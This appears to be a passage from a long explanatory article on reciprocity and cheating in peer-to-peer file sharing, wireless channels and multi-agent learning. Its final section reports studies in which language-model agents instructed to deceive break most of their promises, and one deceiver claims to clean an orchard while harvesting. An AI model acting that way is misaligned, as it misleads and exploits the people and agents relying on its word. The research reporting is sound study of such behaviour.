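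The ranking rule also gives peers no reason to stay once they have the whole file. A peer with the whole file, called a seed, needs no data from others, so they cannot reward it by uploading in return. The 2011 paper proposed a reward for seeding, which requires clients to keep a long-term identifier. Private trackers also give peers a reason to seed, because they admit only members with a good record of uploading.

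### An auction for upload slots

Levin and colleagues argue that the rule works as an auction and that calling it tit-for-tat leads people to misjudge it. Each client divides its upload capacity into s equal parts, and its neighbours bid for them with the data they send it. The s − 1 highest bidders each win one part, and a random neighbour gets the last. A patient player does best to cooperate with a tit-for-tat opponent, but the best bid in this auction is the smallest one that still wins, which is the bid BitTyrant looks for.

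The auction view also shows how a group could cheat. If a client's only bidders are four peers who agree to send it almost nothing, each still gets a fifth of its upload capacity. The client is safe from this only if it has at least as many honest bidders as upload slots.

A client can also gain by not announcing all its pieces at once. A peer bids only for data it lacks, so a client benefits when its neighbours need pieces from it and not from each other. If it announces everything at once, the neighbours fetch different pieces and trade them among themselves. Levin and colleagues had a client announce one more piece only when a neighbour was about to lose interest, and choose the piece that most other neighbours already had. In a PlanetLab test where it joined 20 seconds after the others, this client kept their interest for longer and finished sooner than one that announced everything.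 When all clients withheld pieces this way, downloads took 12 percent longer on average.

Attempts to monopolize a piece by hoarding it failed. In tests on a cluster of 25 machines, the honest clients always got the hoarded piece, and got it earlier than usual, because BitTorrent clients fetch the rarest pieces first.

### Paying back in proportion

To remove the reward for bidding low, Levin and colleagues replace equal slots with shares. A client with upload capacity B sends peer j

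B × (what j sent it last round) / (what all peers sent it last round)

Economists call this proportional response. In their implementation, PropShare, the client spends 80 percent of its capacity this way and uses the rest to try out new peers. For the five peers in the earlier example, the difference is this:

| Peer | Sends (KB/s) | BitTorrent's rule returns | PropShare returns |
|---|---|---|---|
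| A | 40 | 20 | 32 |
| B | 24 | 20 | 19.2 |
| C | 16 | 20 | 12.8 |
| D | 12 | 20 | 9.6 |
| E | 8 | 0 | 6.4 |

If A now cuts its upload to 9 KB/s, it gets 10.4 KB/s instead of 32. One honest bidder is enough to defeat a group of colluding peers, because when they send almost nothing, the honest bidder gets almost the whole 80 KB/s. A peer also can't get more from a neighbour by posing as several peers, since their shares add up to the share it had before.

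Wu and Zhang proved in 2007, in *Proportional response dynamics leads to market equilibrium*, that the exchange settles down when everybody follows this rule. Consider four peers in a row, W, X, Y and Z, each connected only to its immediate neighbours. W and Z can upload 10, X and Y can upload 30, and X and Y begin by splitting their capacity evenly:

| Round | X sends to W | X sends to Y |
|---|---|---|
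| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 10.7 | 19.3 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 19.8 |
| Limit | 10 | 20 |

Y treats Z the same way, so in the limit every peer gets back exactly as much as it sends. Under BitTorrent's rule, X would keep giving W 15 in return for 10, as long as X had upload slots for both neighbours.

Equal returns are not always possible. If two peers that can each upload 10 units are connected only to a third, which can also upload 10, they send it 20 in total and get back 5 each. Because the third peer's capacity is scarce, the rule settles at the exchange rate an efficient market would reach, two units for one, though the first two peers may not find this fair.

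Brânzei explains in *Exchange Markets* (2021) that the proof applies to goods that are worth the same to everyone. Upload capacity is such a good as long as every peer has pieces the others need. Brânzei also surveys a version with money for markets where tastes differ, in which the amounts people receive still converge but prices can swing back and forth forever. *Proportional Response Dynamics in Gross Substitutes Markets* (2025) extends convergence to markets in which a rise in one good's price never lowers demand for the others.

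Wu and Zhang's 2007 result does not carry over to BitTorrent, because they analysed peers that divide their upload bandwidth in proportion to what they receive from each other peer, whereas a BitTorrent client divides it equally among the peers that upload the most to it. Summaries sometimes suggest that the result does apply. *Persistent BitTorrent Trackers* (Wicht, Tong and colleagues, 2025), for instance, describes choking, BitTorrent's refusal to upload to peers that do not reciprocate, and then cites Wu and Zhang for the claim that such protocols quickly become efficient.

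### Can a peer cheat a proportional sharer?

Convergence assumes that every peer follows the rule. Levin and colleagues tested whether one peer could do better by deviating from it, and let that peer know everyone's capacity and bids. Its best strategy divided its upload about 30 percent differently from proportional response, partly because it sent nothing to peers that offered a poor return. This raised its download speed by far less than 1 percent. PropShare is therefore not quite a Nash equilibrium, but a real peer, which doesn't have this information, would gain little by deviating.

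Cheng, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Truthfulness of a Network Resource-Sharing Protocol*, proved a stronger result about two kinds of cheating. A peer in a proportional-sharing network cannot raise its download by understating its capacity, cutting its links to some neighbours, or doing both. In the row of four peers, X downloads 30 if it is honest. If it pretends to have a capacity of only 15, its download settles at 24. If it cuts its link to W, it downloads 22.5.

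The theorem covers only what a peer receives. By holding back half its capacity, X loses 6 units of download but saves 15 units of upload. Its owner may prefer that if they pay for upload or want to use it for something else. Levin and colleagues also leave upload costs out of their model, on the grounds that each user can set a limit. The fast peers in the PlanetLab experiment benefited in a similar way by keeping their surplus for themselves.

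In practice PropShare also needed a memory longer than one round. If p uploads to q as a trial in one round, q uploads in return in the next, but by then p has stopped because it had received nothing from q. The two can keep uploading in alternate rounds, like tit-for-tat players caught in an echo. PropShare therefore averages each peer's last four contributions.

Levin and colleagues compared it with the ordinary client and BitTyrant in 21 live swarms in work published in 2008, giving each client 100 KB/s of upload. PropShare beat the ordinary client clearly in all but one and roughly kept up with BitTyrant, which was often the fastest. They also measured how a single client fares when all the others run one program:

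| Single client | All others run BitTyrant | All others run PropShare |
|---|---|---|
| BitTyrant | 87 seconds | 109 seconds |
| PropShare | 71 seconds | 107 seconds |

A user gained nothing by running BitTyrant among PropShare users, and did better with PropShare among BitTyrant users. But a swarm of PropShare clients was slower than a swarm of BitTyrant clients, which speed up by trading block for block with one another. Nobody has shown that this trading resists cheating.

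### Debts in IPFS

BitTorrent peers trade pieces of one file at a time, and uploading in one swarm gives a client no credit in another. Benet (2014) tried to remove this limit with IPFS, the InterPlanetary File System, a peer-to-peer network that identifies each block of data by a fingerprint of its content. Its exchange protocol, Bitswap, lets two nodes barter any blocks, whatever files they belong to. A node that has nothing its partners want can fetch blocks they are looking for and trade those.

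Each node keeps a ledger for each partner and computes a debt ratio from it:

r = bytes sent to the partner / (bytes received from the partner + 1)

It then serves the partner's next request with probability

P = 1 − 1/(1 + e^(6 − 3r))

| Debt ratio r | What it means | Chance of service |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The partner has taken nothing | 99.8% |
| 1 | The partner has repaid everything | 95% |
| 1.5 | It has repaid two thirds | 82% |
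| 2 | It has repaid half | 50% |
| 3 | It has repaid a third | 5% |

After a refusal, the node ignores the partner for 10 seconds, so the partner can't overcome the low odds by repeating its request rapidly. At r = 3, a partner needs about 21 attempts to get one block, which takes around three and a half minutes.

Bitswap is closer to tit-for-tat than BitTorrent's rule is, because it compares the amounts of data two nodes have sent each other and does not rank partners. It is also generous, and it tolerates more debt between nodes that have exchanged more data. If two nodes have each sent the other a gigabyte, one can take another gigabyte before its chance of being served drops to 50 percent, whereas nodes that have exchanged a megabyte reach that point after one extra megabyte.

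If a node has never sent anything, the denominator of its debt ratio is 1, so the ratio equals the number of bytes it has taken. The node will almost certainly get its first block, but its chance of getting another is practically zero until it sends something back. A free rider could still collect one block from each of many nodes.

A peer that knows the formula can upload less than it downloads, as BitTyrant does. If it uploads two thirds as much to its partners as it downloads from them, they refuse its requests only about one time in five. Benet presented the formula as one choice that works in practice, left the search for better ones to future work, and made the strategy replaceable.

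Later accounts of the software give the ledger a small role. *IPFS and Friends* (Daniel and Tschorsch, 2021) describes how an exchange has worked since version 0.5. A node asks several peers whether they have a block and asks one peer to send it straight away. A peer that has the block sends it, and the steps described do not include checking what the requester owes. Users who want a file stored for the long term can pay others in a cryptocurrency to store it through Filecoin, a separate system.

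BitTorrent leaves even more to the individual client, since the protocol doesn't prescribe how many slots a client should have or how to fill them. In 2025, Wicht and colleagues still described choking as optional, with each peer applying its own heuristics. Downloaders can now pay for uploads here too. With BitTorrent Token, a blockchain currency, a downloader can bid a price per byte, and a peer that accepts the payment keeps uploading to it, even if the downloader has no pieces to trade.

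## New identities, departures and saboteurs

Tit-for-tat assumes that players keep the same identity, stay in the game and care about their own payoffs, but real participants break all three assumptions. An IPFS ledger and a BitTorrent client's ranking both track a peer by its identifier, and in most open networks a peer can freely create a new one.

### What a stranger has to pay

Tit-for-tat cooperates with anyone it has not met before. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects and comes back under a new name after each round earns 5 every round, while an honest player earns 3. Defecting is better however much the player values future payoffs, because the player is never punished.

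*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes what a community can do when members can easily take new identities. In its model, a large group plays a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and mutual defection 0, while a defector facing a cooperator earns 2 and the cooperator gets −1. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. A public record shows everything each identifier has done.

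If names are fixed, cooperation is easy to sustain. Everybody defects against a player who deviated in the previous round, and that player accepts the punishment. The deviator gains 1 and loses 2 a round later, which deters deviation if α is at most 1/2.

If players can take new names at will, the group can still punish collectively by having everybody defect forever once anybody has defected. Players cannot escape this punishment by changing names, but a single accidental defection ends cooperation for the whole group. Limiting the punishment to a few rounds does not help a large group. If 1,000 players each make a mistake once in a thousand moves, 63 percent of rounds contain at least one mistake, so the punishment would hardly ever stop.

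The alternative is to make newcomers pay. Under the strategy Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", a newcomer who meets a veteran cooperates, and the veteran defects with probability q. A newcomer meets a veteran with probability 1 − α and then loses 2q on average. A veteran meets a newcomer with probability α and gains q. Being a veteran is therefore worth (2 − α)q more per round than being a newcomer. A deviator gains 1 now and, if it is still around in the next round, has to start again at the bottom. Deviating does not pay if

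(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1

Each time a veteran collects dues, the pair earns 1 in total instead of 2. If q is as small as the condition allows, the average payoff falls by α/(2 − α):

| Average stay | How often veterans must collect dues | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 51% | 0.5% |
| 10 rounds | 58% | 5.3% |
| 5 rounds | 69% | 11% |

Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does appreciably better than one in which newcomers cooperate while veterans defect against them. Veterans must be better off than newcomers by a certain margin, or they would defect and return under a new identity. A transfer from newcomers to veterans creates this margin with the least total loss, because veterans gain part of what newcomers lose. If newcomers instead start with low stakes, nobody gains what they forgo.

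Online markets had developed such customs on their own. Friedman and Resnick mention that when collectors traded cards for the game Magic, a trader without a reputation had to send a card first and hope that the other would reciprocate.

An explicit entry fee also makes a fresh start expensive, so newcomers can be trusted at once. It works badly when some players are much richer than others. Suppose players stay ten rounds on average, so membership is worth 10, and a rich player feels a fee only a hundredth as much as a poor one. Deterring the rich player from starting over then takes a fee of about 111, which no poor player would pay.

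Friedman and Resnick propose an intermediary who certifies one identifier per person for each community. The intermediary uses a cryptographic method called a blind signature to sign the identifier without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Members cooperate with certified newcomers from the start and defect against uncertified ones. This removes the dues and keeps people anonymous, but someone has to check that nobody applies twice, and an open network usually has no one to do that.

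### Strangers in file sharing

In *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004) simulated a system in which free riders took a new identity after every transaction, a practice known as whitewashing. Each time one player served another, the provider lost 1 point and the recipient gained 7. At the start, a third of the players helped everyone, a third were free riders who helped nobody, and a third reciprocated, helping peers according to how much those peers had given relative to what they had taken. Over time, players tended to switch to strategies that scored better.

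When the reciprocators helped every stranger, cooperation collapsed. Refusing all strangers worked if the players shared their records, because a reciprocator could see that a peer it had never met had helped others. With private records, this strategy failed because two reciprocators meeting for the first time refused each other and never began to cooperate. Even with shared records, it failed in runs that started without unconditional helpers.

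Feldman and colleagues proposed treating strangers according to how strangers had recently behaved. Each player keeps a running ratio r of services strangers have given to services strangers have taken, and helps the next stranger with probability r. The ratio gives old events little weight. If r starts at 1 and ten strangers in a row take help without giving any, it falls to 0.24, and five services from strangers then bring it back almost to 1. This policy did as well as refusing strangers when records were shared and much better when they were private, until the share of players leaving each round reached about a tenth. Players still sometimes refuse to help honest newcomers, but only while whitewashers are active.

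A pair can also charge the entry cost to itself, with no records at all. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, study pairs that follow a fixed sequence of moves and start again from the beginning whenever their moves differ. The restart stands for a defector moving on to a new partner. Cooperation is stable only if the sequence opens with a "hazing period" in which both defect. For patient players it must last at least

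⌊(T − R)/(R − P)⌋ + 1

rounds, where the brackets mean rounding down. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 that is two rounds. After a single opening defection, a player who defects in round 2 and restarts earns 1, 5, 1, 5 and so on, an average of 3, which is as good as steady cooperation. After two it earns 1, 1, 5, an average of 2.33.

A two-round opening deters defection if δ is at least 0.618, the same threshold as for two rounds of mutual punishment, because a defector's punishment is to repeat the opening. A longer opening lowers the threshold towards 1/2, but honest pairs also earn less during the opening, and again if they restart by accident. If 5 percent of rounds end in an accidental restart, a patient pair with a two-round opening averages about 2.8 per round instead of 3.

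Russell and colleagues also simulated populations that copy successful sequences, from 100,000 random starting points. The populations tended to settle on sequences that defect for longer than necessary before cooperating. A sequence that starts cooperating as early as possible does best when paired with itself, but every sequence that defects a little longer exploits it. The method is wasteful compared with Friedman and Resnick's dues, since neither partner receives what the other gives up.

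### One peer posing as many

A peer can also cheat by using several identities at once, which is called a Sybil attack. Under proportional response, this gets the peer nothing extra from any one neighbour, but it can still gain by showing different identities to different neighbours.

Four peers, W, X, Y and Z, are connected in a row and can upload 10, 10, 90 and 90. If all are honest, the exchange settles with W and X trading 10 for 10, and Y and Z trading 90 for 90. X then splits into two identities, one with a capacity of 1 that connects only to W, and the other with a capacity of 9 that connects only to Y.

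| Peer | Downloads if X is honest | Downloads if X splits |
|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 1 |
| X, both identities together | 10 | 18.2 |
| Y | 90 | 99 |
| Z | 90 | 81.8 |

W has no other partner, so it sends its whole 10 in return for 1. Y receives 9 from X and 90 from Z and divides its own 90 in proportion, which gives X another 8.2. Both of X's identities follow the protocol exactly.

Cheng, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Tight incentive analysis of Sybil attacks against the market equilibrium*, measure such attacks by the incentive ratio, the attacker's total download after the split divided by its download when honest. They prove that the ratio is at most two in any network. Wicht and colleagues report that an earlier analysis had put the limit at three. The limit of two is tight, meaning that no lower limit holds for every network. In the row of four, X gets closer to 20 as it sends less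 to W and as Y and Z get larger.

The bound applies to the total download of an attacker that divides a fixed capacity among its identities, once the exchange has settled. It does not limit the harm to others, and in this example W loses nine tenths of its download. It also does not cover BitTorrent's usual rule, under which clients also upload to random peers, so each additional identity gives the attacker another chance of being picked.

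Systems that share reports face a different Sybil attack, since false identities can praise one another. Feldman and colleagues let each player judge reputations from its own position. They treat the players as a network in which the capacity of each link is the amount of service reported between two players. A peer's standing with a player depends on how much could flow through the network from the peer to that player. Colluders who report services for each other therefore gain no standing with outsiders if none of them has served anyone outside the group. In simulations, this method sustained cooperation with a third of the population colluding. Colluders can still defeat it if one member provides real service and then vouches for the others, though that member has to provide all of that service itself. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work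 Systems*, prove impossibility results for reputation mechanisms and propose minimal requirements for resisting such attacks.

### When a peer has finished

Once a peer has its whole file, its δ for that file drops to zero, and it can leave or stop uploading without loss. Cooperation does not unravel before then, despite the last-round argument, because peers finish at different times and rarely know when the others will finish.

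Departing players can do more damage when a good reputation earns them cooperation. Feldman and colleagues simulated players who build up a reputation, then defect under the same identity while others still cooperate with them. When players counted each other's whole history, cooperation held for about 600 rounds, until one player tried this strategy. The others saw how well it did and copied it, and cooperation collapsed. Counting only recent behaviour prevented the collapse, but it also means that a peer gets no credit for what it gave long ago.

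To give peers a reason to stay, a system must make what they do for one file count towards the next. *Building Better Incentives for Robustness in BitTorrent* proposes a reward scheme in which clients remember which long-term identifiers have seeded to them. When a client later seeds a file, it allocates its upload slots by lottery. Every peer gets one ticket, and past seeders get extra tickets in proportion to the logarithm of the data they gave. In simulations with 2,000 clients and a one-gigabyte file, clients that rewarded each other downloaded up to 50 percent faster than unrewarded ones.

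A peer can't escape a bad record by taking a new identity, because new identities start without rewards. Many new identities would still collect one ticket each, so the seeder reserves part of its capacity for peers that have seeded before. The simulation gave clients invented histories, so it doesn't show how often real clients would meet again. For A to be rewarded, it must seed to B, and B must later seed something that A wants. According to the paper, this should happen among people with the same habits, such as viewers who download a new television episode every week.

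### Private trackers and signed receipts

Private trackers use indirect reciprocity, which doesn't require the same two peers to meet again. They admit only registered members, and a central server records each member's ratio, the amount uploaded divided by the amount downloaded, across all files. A member whose ratio falls too low can lose access, regardless of which peers it downloaded from.

Wicht and colleagues point out that the arrangement relies on figures reported by members' own software, so a member can inflate them, and moderators can look for fraud only afterwards. They also note that the records disappear with the server. When European police shut down the music tracker OiNK in 2007, others soon replaced it, but former members could not transfer their ratios.

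A third weakness is what researchers call a credit squeeze. Every byte one member downloads is uploaded by another, so members' upload-to-download ratios cannot all be high. Suppose ten members each download 10 gigabytes from one another, and a member with a fast connection supplies 55 of the 100. The other nine upload an average of 5 gigabytes each, for an average ratio of 0.5. Even if they are willing to upload more and leave their computers on all night, they have nobody left to upload to.

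The design that Wicht and colleagues published in November 2025 replaces self-reported figures with receipts:

1. A peer that receives a piece checks it and signs a receipt naming the file, the piece, the sender and the time period.
2. The sender collects receipts and passes them to the tracker in batches.
3. The tracker checks the signatures, rejects old or repeated receipts, credits the sender and charges the receivers.
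4. The tracker writes the totals to a blockchain, where a successor can read them if the tracker shuts down.

A receiver that refuses to sign gets no further pieces, so the sender risks little. Signing a receipt takes 0.84 milliseconds. For a one-gigabyte file in 2-megabyte pieces at 1 megabyte per second, that adds up to 0.43 seconds in a download of about 1,000 seconds. Throughput in the simulated downloads still fell by 4.2 percent, because most of the delay comes from sending receipts back and forth. Smaller pieces and faster connections raise the overhead. At 20 megabytes per second, a 256-kilobyte piece arrives every 12.8 milliseconds, and each exchange of receipts holds up the transfer.

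Receipts stop a member from inventing uploads to honest peers, but two accounts can still sign false receipts for each other. Wicht and colleagues argue that this brings no net benefit, because the receiving account loses the credit that the other gains. That is weak protection if the receiving account is disposable, especially as every new account starts with some free credit. The system is protected by the difficulty of getting a new account, which requires an interview or a sponsor who answers for the people they invite. It therefore depends on a community that knows its members.

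The receipts do not ease a credit squeeze either, beyond the starting credit. The public record also creates a new risk for a community that may attract the police, since anyone who links a member's key to an internet address can follow that member's activity. Wicht and colleagues propose temporary keys and encrypted totals to counter this risk.

### A station that wants to do harm

Every threat described so far works by lowering the offender's own payoff, which does not deter a saboteur. Under the matching rule, a saboteur can also make the others do most of the damage. Chen and Leneutre note that if a malicious station shrinks its window, the others shrink theirs to match, and if the window is small enough the network stops working.

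The size of the effect follows from the same formulas as before. Twenty stations use the best common window of 375, until one of them drops to 9. The table shows the share of time in which each station's data gets through, depending on what the other nineteen do:

| Response of the other nineteen | Each of the nineteen | Station with window 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Stay at 375 | 1.3% | 59% |
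| Go down to 100 and no further | 2.2% | 28% |
| Match it at 9 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The attack alone cuts the nineteen stations' throughput by about two thirds, and they lose most of the rest by matching the saboteur's window. The saboteur can leave after a single ten-second round. Since the rule only lowers windows, the nineteen stations' windows would stay at 9, and the channel would carry data about 7 percent of the time. In a multi-hop network, the small window also spreads one hop per round to stations far outside the saboteur's radio range.

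Tolerance limits the damage from a short attack. If stations follow Chen and Leneutre's generous version of the rule and average over five rounds, a station that sets its window to 9 for one round appears to have a window of about 302, and matching that does almost no harm. A saboteur that stays at 9 for five rounds still pulls everyone's window down. The stations need to know how noisy their measurements are, and averaging also delays the response to selfish cheats.

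A floor, meaning a window below which no station follows, limits the damage however long the saboteur stays. With a floor of 100, the nineteen stations do better than if they had matched fully or not at all. But the floor also protects the cheats that the matching rule exists to deter. A selfish station at window 9 would have 28 percent of the channel's time instead of 4.1 percent for as long as it liked, as the last column of the table shows. The right floor also depends on the number of stations, since 100 is above the best window for five stations.

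Exclusion avoids this conflict by punishing only the offender. In gossip or file sharing, the other peers simply stop sending to it. On a radio channel, the other stations would have to jam its packets, as Čagalj and colleagues proposed, and a saboteur that does not mind being jammed can keep occupying the channel. The honest stations at least keep their own contention windows unchanged, so the damage is limited to what the saboteur can do by itself.

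Exclusion also works only if offenders cannot change their names or borrow someone else's. In Friedman and Resnick's model with fixed names, if a small share ε of moves goes wrong, players who punish only the deviator lose at most 2ε of their average payoff. Friedman and Resnick expect malicious players to have about the same effect as mistakes. If players can easily get new names, the group has to penalize every newcomer or punish collectively, in which case one hostile player can bring down the whole system. Friedman and Resnick found it hard to imagine that nobody would do this for fun.

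## When the players are learning systems or language-model agents

So far, a designer has written the rule, and the question has been whether an owner would gain by replacing it. A learning system adjusts its own rule in response to the payoffs it observes, so reciprocity has to be advantageous at every step of learning, not only after everyone has adopted it.

### Learners that choose how much to reciprocate

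Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 learners playing the donation game with a benefit b of 1 and a cost c of 0.5. Each learner's strategy consists of two probabilities: p, the chance that it helps after the other player helped, and q, the chance that it helps after a refusal. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0, and a player who always refuses has 0 for both. The learners start with random values of p and q. In each step, every learner plays all the others, then shifts its p and q in the direction that would raise its average payoff fastest. The learning rate sets how far it shifts.

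Whether a learner gains by helping more depends on its partners. If it helps one percentage point more often, it loses c for each extra act. Its partner, with its own p and q, then helps p − q percentage points more often, which is worth b(p − q) to the learner per extra act. The learner therefore gains overall only if the partner's p − q is above c/b, which is one half here. Among random strategies p − q averages zero, so at the start every learner reduces both p and q.

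When all learners have the same learning rate, they stop returning help as well as forgiving refusals, and the whole population ends up always refusing. When the rates range from 0.01 to 0.39, the fast learners soon refuse almost everything while the slow ones have hardly changed. The slow learners then seldom receive help, so staying willing to return it (p) barely lowers their payoff, whereas forgiving a refusal (q) lowers it by c each time. Against a population that always refuses, q falls 999 times as fast as p, so slow learners that started with a high p end up close to tit-for-tat.

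A minority of strong reciprocators can shift the population towards cooperation. When two of them meet, they keep copying each other, so one extra act of help comes back many times. For a learner whose own p − q is 0.9, Wolfe and Plotkin's formula implies that one partner with a p − q of 0.9 outweighs about forty partners with 0.1. After about 5,800 steps, all the learners returned help almost every time, and their forgiveness then rose slowly towards one half. This is generous tit-for-tat, and two such players earn 0.499 a round, almost the maximum.

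In these undisturbed runs, the learning rates decided the outcome early, by determining whether reciprocators had survived by the time forgiveness vanished. When Wolfe and Plotkin took the varied population at that point and gave every learner the same low rate, it still reached generous tit-for-tat. When they gave the uniform population varied rates at the same point, it still ended in refusal.

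The learners end up at the ceiling on forgiveness, where a partner loses nothing by refusing to help, so the outcome is fragile. If they all become slightly more forgiving, p − q drops below c/b and every learner gains by helping less. A population with equal learning rates recovered from such disturbances in none of 500 simulations, while one with varied rates recovered in all 500. Even the varied population was unsettled for a long time, because one learner kept drifting towards exploitation and the others responded by forgiving less.

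Cooperation also needed a large group and a high ratio of benefit to cost. Groups of ten had mixed outcomes, and at some ratios no spread of learning rates produced cooperation. Small random errors in the updates also brought a uniform population close to generous tit-for-tat, but two noisy learners alone still ended in mutual defection. Two neighbours that relay each other's packets are in the same position as that pair. The learners also know exactly which change would most increase their payoff against the whole population, whereas a real device would have to estimate this from a few encounters.

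### Learning to share a channel

Stations sharing a radio channel can learn to hold back from sending without reciprocity. Szczech, Wojnar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bandits Learn to Share a Channel?*, simulated a slotted channel on which each station runs a bandit, a simple learner that repeatedly chooses among a few options and learns only from the rewards they bring. In each of 30,000 slots, a station either sends or stays silent, and gets 1 for a packet that arrives, −1 for a collision and 0 for silence. No station sees what the others do or punishes them.

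The outcome depended on the learning algorithm. With softmax, all stations settled on nearly the same sending probability, and total throughput came close to 1/e, or about 37 percent of slots, the best that many stations can reach by sending at random with equal shares. They did this without knowing how many stations there were, whereas Chen and Leneutre's stations need either that number or a joint search. With two versions of Thompson sampling, a few stations, or only one, sent in almost every slot and the rest fell silent. When only one station sent, the channel carried a packet in nearly every slot, which was efficient but extremely unfair.

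The penalty for collisions discourages stations from sending too often, much as retaliation does under the matching rule. Suppose that twenty stations each send in 3.6 percent of slots. Half of all packets then collide, so sending earns 0 on average, the same as silence, and no station gains by changing how often it sends. Total throughput is 0.358, compared with 0.377 at the best common probability of 5 percent. The rewards alone therefore make a nearly efficient outcome stable.

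An owner who counts only delivered packets is not affected by this penalty. If that owner's station sends in every slot, the others collide whenever they send, so they earn −1 for sending and 0 for silence. They learn to stay silent, which leaves the aggressor the whole channel. Stations that follow the matching rule would instead send more often until the aggressor gained nothing. The bandits do better than that rule when the channel is noisy, because random errors that looked like collisions lowered their throughput only in proportion to the error rate and did not start the downward drift that misread windows cause.

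*Decentralized Spatial Reuse Optimization in Wi-Fi* (Wilhelmi, Bellalta and colleagues, 2026) simulates two neighbouring Wi-Fi networks. Each access point chooses its transmission power and its sensing threshold, which is how strong a neighbour's signal must be before the access point waits for it to finish. If both choose well, they can transmit at the same time. Here too there is no punishment, and each access point observes only its own throughput and estimates how well it would have done with other settings.

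The access point learns by tracking regret. For every pair of settings, it estimates how much higher its total payoff would have been if it had used the second setting whenever it used the first, and it switches to the second when that difference grows large enough. Rules of this type lead towards a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint choices in which no player gains by consistently swapping one of its choices for another. Such an equilibrium can be better for every player than a Nash equilibrium.

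With the access points 5 metres apart, the highest-power setting was best for both, and both the ordinary reward-seeking learners and the regret-based learners found it. At 4 metres, two access points at high power would have destroyed each other's packets, and both did best by lowering their power and ignoring the neighbour's signal. There, the reward-seeking learners performed the same as the default settings, while the regret-based learners found the best available settings and averaged more than 80 Mbit/s. In random layouts, the regret-based learners usually gained too, and they gained more when the networks were further apart.

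This restraint comes partly from how the designers wrote the estimates. Each access point is programmed to assume that its neighbour acts in good faith, and it lowers its estimate for any setting that would silence a neighbour it cannot hear. An owner could remove that reduction, and the other access point's rule would not punish the change. The study covered only two networks at a time, with the same learning rule in both.

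### Bidding for capacity

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can also act as a player. It receives the rules and the history as text and answers with a move. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents based on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each agent gets a share equal to its bid divided by all bids, and pays its bid. If the whole capacity is worth 2 to each of two agents, an agent that bids x against y earns

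2x/(x + y) − x

At the Nash equilibrium, each player bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the capacity but earns 0.9.

Yao and colleagues found that agents told to maximise the current round's payoff converged on the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise the total over many rounds changed their behaviour slowly, and the result depended on their first moves. The agents cooperated steadily only with a third prompt, in which the researchers pointed out that lower bids on both sides would help everybody, suggested signalling with a low bid, and told the agent to match low bids and punish high ones. In three successive runs of ten rounds, the agents given this prompt came close to the efficient outcome and finally settled there.

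This prompt contains tit-for-tat almost in full, so the experiment tests whether a model can carry out reciprocity, not whether it can discover it. The agents used some judgement in following the strategy. In one round, an agent had bid 0.1 and its opponent 0.2. Strict tit-for-tat would have raised the agent's bid to 0.2, but the agent calculated that it already earned more than at the start and stayed at 0.1 to invite its opponent down. This is risky because the best reply to a bid of 0.1 is about 0.35, which earns 1.21 for a round and leaves the low bidder with 0.35. If the low bidder then matches, the general test gives a threshold of δ ≥ 0.55.

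To cooperate, the agents also needed to know each other's bids. With two players, an agent that knows the total can work out the other's bid by subtracting its own. With more players, cooperation emerged only when the agents saw each bid. When they saw only the total, they acted erratically and did not approach the efficient point, even though each agent's payoff depends only on its own bid and the total. Reciprocating requires more information than calculating payoffs, because the total does not show which player to match. Cooperation also broke down abruptly once the agents' valuations differed too much.

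### Language models in the repeated dilemma

The earliest baseline is *Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, published in final form in 2025. GPT-4 did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when it acted in its own interest, but after a single defection by the other player it kept defecting, as grim trigger does.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested the effect of noise and whether messages help. They used Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from 2025, and the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. One move in ten was switched to its opposite, and the prompt included a warning about unintended moves. They also told the model there was a 70 percent chance of another round, just above the 2/3 that tit-for-tat needs, but every game lasted 30 rounds.

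When agents with no special instructions could not exchange messages, they behaved like stricter variants of tit-for-tat and fell into the alternating retaliation it can produce. In one game, both cooperated until one defected in round 6 to test the other. They then took turns retaliating. By round 20, each had concluded that the other would not return to cooperation, and both defected until the end.

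In the other version, each agent could send one sentence per round, and the chance that a neutral agent cooperated after a round of mutual defection rose from 0.09 to 0.22. The messages served roughly the same purpose as the reports between nodes in DARWIN. An agent could say that it had defected by mistake or promise to cooperate next, and the neutral agents broke only about 1 percent of these promises.

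The scheme shares DARWIN's weakness of depending on honest reports. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84 percent of their promises to cooperate. In the two-player game this did not benefit them in the long run, because their partners could stop cooperating with them. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the measured payoffs to calculate how a mixed population would evolve, and the deceivers died out if messages were allowed.

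The result reversed in a game where four players share an orchard. In every round each player either harvests or cleans up waste, and no apples grow without enough cleaning. When the agents could send messages, one deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 7.13 a round instead of 3.76, while each of the others earned 1.38 instead of 2.14. The deceiver often announced that it was cleaning while it harvested. The others could not punish it by cleaning less without also hurting one another, just as honest stations on a shared channel cannot aim ordinary retaliation at one offender.

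Misunderstanding can also have sources other than noise. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, play against fixed strategies without telling it which one it faced. Against tit-for-tat, the model misidentified its opponent's strategy in almost half of the rounds. In about 95 percent of those rounds, it had named the right strategy earlier in its reasoning and then dropped it.

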